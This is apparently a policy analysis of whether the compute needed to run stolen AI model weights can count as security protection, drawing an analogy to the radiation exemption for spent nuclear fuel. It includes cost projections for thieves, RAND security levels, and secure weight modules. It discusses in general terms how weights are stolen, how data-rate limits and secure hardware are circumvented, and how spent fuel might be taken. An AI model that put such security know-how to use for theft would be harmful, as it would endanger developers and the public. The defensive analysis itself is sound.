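In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running AI at home, Osman (2026) predicted that in about 18 months a model running on a single 32 GB gaming card would match GLM-5.2. The weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, take up about 440 GB. If the two models are similar in size, memory requirements would have to fall roughly fourteenfold, or nearly sixfold a year, to meet his forecast. That is slower than the trend Puri found, but it applies to a much higher level of ability.

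### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Falling costs do not necessarily let smaller groups catch up with the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a model of training costs. Suppose a model's performance depends on the money spent on computing, $I$, multiplied by how efficiently that money produces performance, $E$:

$$\text{performance} = f(I \times E)$$

When efficiency doubles, a given level of performance costs half as much, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

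Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold each year. As a rough example, suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model whose training compute cost $100 million. At that rate, a company willing to spend $10 million could reproduce the ability after about 15 months, and a group with $100,000 could do so after nearly four years. By the time the company catches up, the original developer could spend $100 million to train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

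The model assumes that each group uses only what it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing weights spreads an ability fully and irreversibly, and theft does the same for everyone who gets a copy. In the example, the group with $100,000 would have the trained weights at once and would need money only to run them, so the public would lose almost four years to prepare.

The leaders' advantage may provide some protection during and after that time, since they could use better models to detect attacks, for example. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities favour the attacker. Even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model adds little to a particular task. If an old model is already good enough for a given misuse, the leaders' newer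 models do not make it less dangerous.

### What pushes costs up

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of about 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If this year's best model completes a benchmark for $10, next year's might cost $30 to $180, while matching this year's score would cost $1 or $2.

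The barrier can therefore rise with each new frontier model while falling for every existing one. A developer might correctly report every year that its latest model needs more hardware than the last, but that gives no protection against someone who already holds an older copy, since the old weights do not grow.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that much of the increase in cost per task comes from models completing longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as human labour on tasks they succeed at half the time, and that this percentage has not risen as the models improved. Falling costs would therefore help a thief who wanted to run a small task, but months of research would still be expensive.

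Hardware can also become more expensive. Memory was scarce in 2026 because data centres were buying so much of it, and the price of Apple's 512 GB workstation rose from about $19 per gigabyte of memory in 2025 to $44 in 2026.

A shortage of this kind could delay a thief for several years, because new memory factories take a long time to build. But the delay lasts only until prices fall again. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter was still doubling about every nine months in 2026.

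### A projection for one model

The hypothetical closed model with 10 trillion parameters would need five eight-accelerator servers. Renting all five costs $4,800 a day, or $144,000 for 30 days. Someone with $5,000 could already run the model for a day, which might be enough for a few expert questions, but the projection is for a thief who needs it for a month.

If the cost halves every $h$ years, the time until it falls from $C$ to a budget of $B$ is

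$$t = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)$$

This formula has the same form as the one for old spent fuel. For the stolen weights, the slow rate is a factor of 1.3 a year, from cheaper hardware alone. The fast rate is a factor of 2.5 a year, which combines a doubling of hardware performance per dollar every two years with the 1.8-fold yearly gain in useful work per unit of arithmetic. The fast rate probably counts some hardware improvements twice, so it is a cautious choice for a defender. For other models with the same ability, the slow and fast rates are factors of 5 and 10 a year, from Gundlach and colleagues.

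| Budget for a month | Stolen weights, slow | Stolen weights, fast | Same ability, slow | Same ability, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 4 years | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| $5,000 | 13 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| $500 | 22 years | 6.2 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |

With a budget of $5,000, the thief must wait between 3.7 and 13 years to afford a month of running the stolen model. Even if the stolen weights become cheaper to run at the fast rate and rival models at the slow one, the thief can afford a rival more than a year and a half earlier. The slow rate is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-value open-weight models, which a thief could use without a company's safeguards.

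If another round of compression halved the hardware the stolen model needs without ruining it, the thief would wait 2.6 years less at the slow rate and about nine months less at the fast one. The thief might also use the stolen model to train a smaller one by distillation, which would take some computing at the start but greatly reduce the computing needed for each later use.

### Keeping a copy for later

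A thief can store the weights at almost no cost while waiting. At about 4.65 bits per weight, the hypothetical model takes up 5.8 TB, which fits on one or two ordinary hard disks. A spare copy protects against deterioration, and keeping the file safe takes no special equipment.

For most thieves, however, the projection suggests that the copy will be worth little by the time they can afford to run it, because they could then download an equally good open model. A state with its own data centres could run the copy immediately, which would give it an advantage over users of open models for about four months in general ability, or six to seven months in cyber tasks. Stealing the model before its release would extend that advantage by the months in which the developer was still preparing it.

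These conclusions depend on companies continuing to publish strong models. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag of open-weight models at 5 to 22 months. If the lag is 22 months and the compute barrier falls at the fast rate, a thief with $50,000 could run the stolen model after 14 months and would have an advantage for the next eight. If companies stopped publishing their best models, or left certain dangerous knowledge out of them, a stored copy could remain valuable for much longer. An average score for general ability would not show that this knowledge was missing.

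An old copy can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe improvements that come from outside a model, such as better tools, software that coordinates several copies, and more computing for each task. They cite a method that used extra computing to make a model with only 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's o3-mini on some tests. Once someone publishes such a technique, anyone can apply it to a stored model. Ord cites an estimate that 10 times more inference can help as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute, though the gains often level off. As computing gets cheaper, a thief could therefore get better answers from the old copy instead of the same answers for less money.

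The stolen copy's value also depends on its intended use. In financial trading, or in research where rival states compete, it loses value as competitors' newer models improve. A cyberattack may fail because defenders have since fixed the weaknesses the model can find. Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may stay useful for decades, unless governments have used the time to control the materials or prepare treatments.

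When the radiation around spent fuel fades, its owner can add guards or irradiate it again, but a developer has no similar way to restore the barrier around a stolen copy of a model. If the developer relied on the cost of running the model to justify weaker security, that cost has to stay high for as long as the copy could do harm, and nobody can predict on the day of the theft how hardware prices and software will change.

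## Deciding how much protection a built-in barrier may replace

Whoever sets the security rules for a model has to decide, before any theft, how far the compute needed to run it should count as protection. For radiation, the first US nuclear security rule set a single number in 1969. RAND's scheme for protecting weights, which both Google and Anthropic refer to, has no such number for compute.

### Compute in current security schemes

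RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The table gives a few of the measures that each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, logs of access to sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
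| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four independent layers, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also needs everything from levels 1 to 3. RAND makes none of its listed measures optional for models that are expensive to run. It calls the barrier to misusing a model "low" once someone has its weights, and warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. The need for compute makes practically none of the 38 kinds of attack on RAND's list harder, so by that reasoning it cannot make up for a gap in the defences against them.

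RAND does not specify which security level a given model needs. A developer could therefore argue that its model needs a lower level because few attackers could run it, and nothing in the scheme supports or rules out that argument.

The scheme does use another built-in property, the size of the file. A server that produces 49,000 tokens a second sends out about 17 GB of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token. If hardware limited outgoing data to that rate, sending out a 610 GB file would take 36 days. But if 36 such servers shared one outgoing connection, its limit would have to be 36 times higher, and the same file could be sent out in a day. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would harm legitimate use.

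In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They write that a stolen weight file gives an attacker "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training technique helps only someone with enough compute, data and engineers to use it. They allow a developer that expects attackers to concentrate on its weights to choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for its techniques. The lower level is based on that expectation, not on the compute a thief would need, and they point out that a thief without chips could sell the technique to someone who has them.

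Neither RAND scheme reduces the required protection because of the compute needed to run stolen weights. Developers' own frameworks are mostly voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these frameworks, found that 11 of them include weight security.

Google organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm. For misuse, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google sets a "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's security must now cover insiders and that Anthropic names RAND's level 4 in its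 recommendations for the industry. The measures in a RAND level are the same whether the model runs on four chips or 400.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains an exemption based on capability rather than compute. Developers who sign the code need not apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption relaxes protection because substitutes exist, which fits the evidence that most thieves could download an equally good model before they could afford to run a large stolen one.

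### Differences that affect the credit

Radiation can slow a thief and so give the guards more time. The need for compute matters only once the thief has a copy of the weights, so it cannot replace any particular security measure. At most, it is a reason to expect less harm from a theft and so to aim for a lower security level.

Someone stealing spent fuel has to absorb the radiation dose in person or bring heavy shielding, but someone else can pay for the compute to run stolen weights, such as a sponsor or a company that hasn't noticed its account is being used. A defender therefore needs to know what dose the fuel thieves would accept and how they might reduce it, but for the compute barrier needs to know the budget of everyone who might end up with the weights.

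Police can find stolen fuel and return it, and its radiation helps them search, but nobody can recall a copied file. This affects how long each barrier has to last. If an owner adds guards on the day the radiation credit lapses, the fuel still in the pool is fully protected from then on. A developer that adds security later protects itself only against later thefts. A credit for compute is therefore safe only if

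$$t_{\text{afford}} > L$$

where $t_{\text{afford}}$ is the time from the theft until an attacker can pay for the misuse, and $L$ is how long the stolen copy stays more useful than anything the attacker could get without stealing. For the hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, someone with $5,000 to spend on a month of use would have to wait 3.7 to 13 years. Estimates of how long free models take to catch up range from 4 to 22 months, so the condition holds for that thief. It fails for a state that can run the model immediately. It may also fail if the model has dangerous knowledge that free models lack, since $L$ could then be decades.

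An inspector who doubts the dose rate around spent fuel can measure it again. A developer can count its model's parameters and measure how fast the model runs on different machines, but it has to forecast attackers' budgets, chip prices and future software, and it may never find out whether the forecast was right.

### A procedure for granting credit

A defender can still take both barriers through the same six steps:

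1. Name the misuse that security should prevent and the quantity it requires, such as 5 kg of uranium-235 or a billion tokens.
2. Measure the barrier to that misuse. For fuel, this means the dose a thief would receive during the whole job. For a model, it means the hardware, time and money needed to run the smallest version that still works.
3. Test the barrier against the most capable attacker who might plausibly want the material, including anyone to whom the thief could sell it.
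4. Set an expiry date using the fastest plausible rate of decline. For a model, also check that the barrier would outlast the usefulness of a copy stolen on the last day of the credit.
5. Grant credit only for what the barrier would still prevent on that date.
6. Name the protection that will replace the barrier, and have it ready before the credit expires.

If a built-in barrier lets an owner spend less on guards, the owner should not be the only one to decide which attackers to plan for, because assuming weak ones saves money. At the most sensitive nuclear sites, the NRC defines the attackers and the licensee has to plan for them. AI developers mostly make this judgement themselves. Frontier Risk criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's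 risk reports, and that review could cover which attackers the company assumed.

### Research reactor fuel seven years after discharge

Suppose a store contains 45 fuel elements from a high-powered research reactor. Each began with 280 grams of uranium-235 at 93 percent enrichment, and the reactor burned 60 percent of it. That leaves 112 grams in each element and 5.04 kg in the store, just over the Category I threshold. Based on Pond and Matos's calculations, seven years after discharge each element gives off about 150 rem per hour at a distance of one metre. Under current US rules, the fuel stays exempt from the theft requirements for about eight more years.

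The misuse is theft of a Category I quantity for a weapon, so a criminal group would need all 45 elements. Koelling and Barts estimated the total dose to a careful thief at the threshold dose rate. Scaling their estimate up to 150 rem per hour gives 75 to 150 rem, if the building and the number of elements are similar to the ones they assumed. Some of the group might be sick for a day, but the dose would probably kill none of them. Fear might still keep an uninformed group away, but regulators can't check what a group knows, so the owner should get no credit for that deterrence.

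A state that owns the reactor already has the fuel, and the radiation would not stop it from diverting the uranium. International inspections are meant to catch such a diversion. Another state could give its agents shielding and has the means to separate the uranium afterwards. The barrier protects even less against either state than against the criminal group.

It takes about 10,000 rem per hour to stop someone within minutes, 67 times what this fuel gives off. By that measure, the radiation stopped being a sufficient barrier long ago, though the legal exemption has eight years left. The radiation would still help detect a theft, since one of the Los Alamos alternatives relied on an alarm that much less radioactive fuel would trigger. The owner could count the radiation towards one detector in the alarm system if the alarm reaches guards who can arrive in time.

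The site would have to restore the other measures for a Category I quantity or, if it is a US research reactor, the Category II rules with their additions. Sending the fuel to a better-protected site would also solve the problem, and might cost less than guarding 45 small elements for decades.

The same steps would give a power reactor assembly more credit, because a criminal group would need a heavy shielded cask to move it. An owner could reasonably take fewer measures against theft by such a group, reviewing them as the radiation weakens. Against a state with cranes and casks, the assembly would again get no credit. In either case, the owner would have to keep the protection against sabotage.

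### A closed model with a trillion parameters

Suppose a developer has a closed model the size of Mistral Large 4 that is better at cyberattacks than any free model. A criminal group wants to use it to break into small companies' networks. Each attempt would cost about $560 on a rented server, so if three in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $1,900.

The group can afford this on the day of the theft, so $t_{\text{afford}}$ is zero and the developer gets no credit. The answer would be the same for a mass messaging campaign.

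A state might want the model for AI research. A stock of chips like the one DeepSeek reportedly has could run the equivalent of at least 1,700 researchers, so the credit against a state with similar resources is also zero. Compute would limit a state that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, which would take 3,600 to 36,000 eight-accelerator servers. This limit helps the developer estimate how much the state would gain from a theft, but the state could still do serious harm with the chips it has.

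The developer has a stronger case for credit when misuse is more expensive. Suppose one success cost $10 million and a criminal group had $1 million. The cost would have to fall tenfold before the group could afford it. At the fast rate for fixed weights, a factor of 2.5 a year, this would take about two and a half years, and free models will probably catch up sooner. The credit would therefore hold over time if that group were the only attacker, but it fails because the group could sell the file to a state that can run it now.

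Security against the criminal group means RAND's level 3. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the first line of defence for Google's developers as giving people access only while they need it. Security against the state means level 4 or 5. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable and expected that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A developer that cannot reach that level should report the remaining risk openly or keep the model off the internet, because calling the compute barrier a substitute would make the gap harder to see without closing it.

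### The case from limited security budgets

Brundage argues that strong security hurts companies mainly by slowing their work, much more than through the price of equipment. Some employees contribute less if fewer of them can access the weights, and fewer people work on each problem if teams cannot share ideas. In 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would be untenable. Requiring security clearances for everyone would shut out the many non-citizens these companies depend on.

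GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. If developers cannot afford every measure, giving credit for the compute needed to run stolen weights might help them spend less on guarding models that few thieves could run.

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the case in which this argument is strongest. If developers stopped increasing training compute, the training cost a thief avoids would fall about fourfold each year as chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. Securing the weights would then be worth less each year, at least against thieves who wanted to run the model at scale.

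Brundage would save money by protecting fewer things, but he does not conclude that weights need less protection. He puts them first because they are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Someone can remember an algorithmic idea and explain it to a competitor in a sentence or two, so Brundage expects that protecting most ideas will cost too much. He can accept this partly because ideas are useful only to people with computing hardware, which he considers "relatively governable".

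In effect, Brundage counts the need for compute as some protection for ideas but none for weights. This distinction is sensible because someone who steals a training method still has to train a model, which took Mistral 3,800 chips, while running stolen weights can take as few as four.

He also thinks the costs can come down. Governments could fund shared research, and companies could publish secure designs for others to copy. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies protect extremely well even though billions of people depend on them. Both can be kept secret while people use them through a narrow, well-understood channel.

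The compute barrier could still help a developer decide which models to protect first, though it does not justify leaving any of them out. If two models are equally dangerous and only one can go into the most secure data centre this year, the developer should move the one that more attackers could run. The other would keep its existing security and move as soon as there was room.

### What a larger credit would save

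A credit that removed protection would save less than it seems, because the compute barrier mostly stops amateurs and small groups, and a developer can stop many of them with the fairly cheap measures of levels 1 and 2. The measures that slow research most belong to levels 4 and 5, which are meant to stop states that already have the chips. The levels are cumulative, so a developer that needs level 4 must keep the lower ones even if amateurs would struggle to run its model.

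A large credit might also reward developers for making models inefficient, much as the radiation exemption gave some owners a reason to run their reactors. Some developers already deliberately slow their models. According to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), a method called TaylorMLP discourages abuse by releasing weights in a form that typically runs up to eight times slower than the original.

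Better chips alone would take about eight years to offset an eightfold increase in the compute needed to run stolen weights. At the fast rate, this would take little more than two years. If somebody recovers the original weights, the protection is lost at once. The paper sets out formal tests for this danger and notes that even a weak test can expose some schemes as "blatantly insecure". Legitimate users also face the slowdown every time they run the model.

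### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Encryption can protect weights in storage and between machines, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during that step. The chip runs the model in an isolated area with encrypted memory and can prove to outsiders which software is running there. RAND includes this at level 4, although in 2024 it considered the technology unready for production. Brundage wrote a year later that it could not yet handle full-size production models.

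In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* described joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into everyday use, but noted a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. The protection depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that physical access to the hardware can still expose readable weights.

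*AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, and fixed pathways would keep them out of the area that handles questions and answers. A separate circuit would check that the chip was performing only valid operations. The enclosure would erase its secrets if it detected an attempt to open it.

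Like radiation, such a module would be a built-in barrier that acts during the theft. A thief who carried it away would have a sealed box and no file to copy. Its protection would not decay on a schedule or weaken as chip prices fall, but it could end suddenly if someone discovered a flaw, and every module of the same design might fail together. Any credit for it should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless skilled testers have tried again to break in and failed.

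No such module is ready for use. It would need the equivalent of a full AI accelerator inside the enclosure, whereas today's hardware security modules, which guard encryption keys, contain fairly simple chips. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states will by itself take 18 months to four years. To be practical, the module should also reduce speed only slightly, with a suggested target of less than 10 percent.

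Even a perfect module would have to answer questions, and an attacker could train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The developer could shorten the answers, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but these measures can make the model less useful to honest customers. *AI Security Priorities* treats distillation as an open problem that researchers must solve before the module can deliver its full benefit.

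The module would also protect only the copies of the weights inside it. Its proposed accelerator runs trained models but does not train them, so the weights would first exist on ordinary hardware, where the developer might also keep backups. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a well-secured main system. Any credit should therefore apply to each copy separately, as the US radiation exemption applies to each fuel element.

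Several contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The disclosed conflicts concern the recommendations on testing, auditing and standards, but a module would also need a lot of testing. RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosure before they assessed the paper. The experts consulted for the paper ranked the module eighth in importance among their priorities and confidential computing fourth.

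If the module works and passes its tests, a developer could relax some software controls around the machines that serve customers and let more employees use the model without giving them a way to copy it. The developer should still keep the guards. Brundage wants extensive physical security even around chips that nobody should be able to extract weights from, with several people watching anyone who comes near them.
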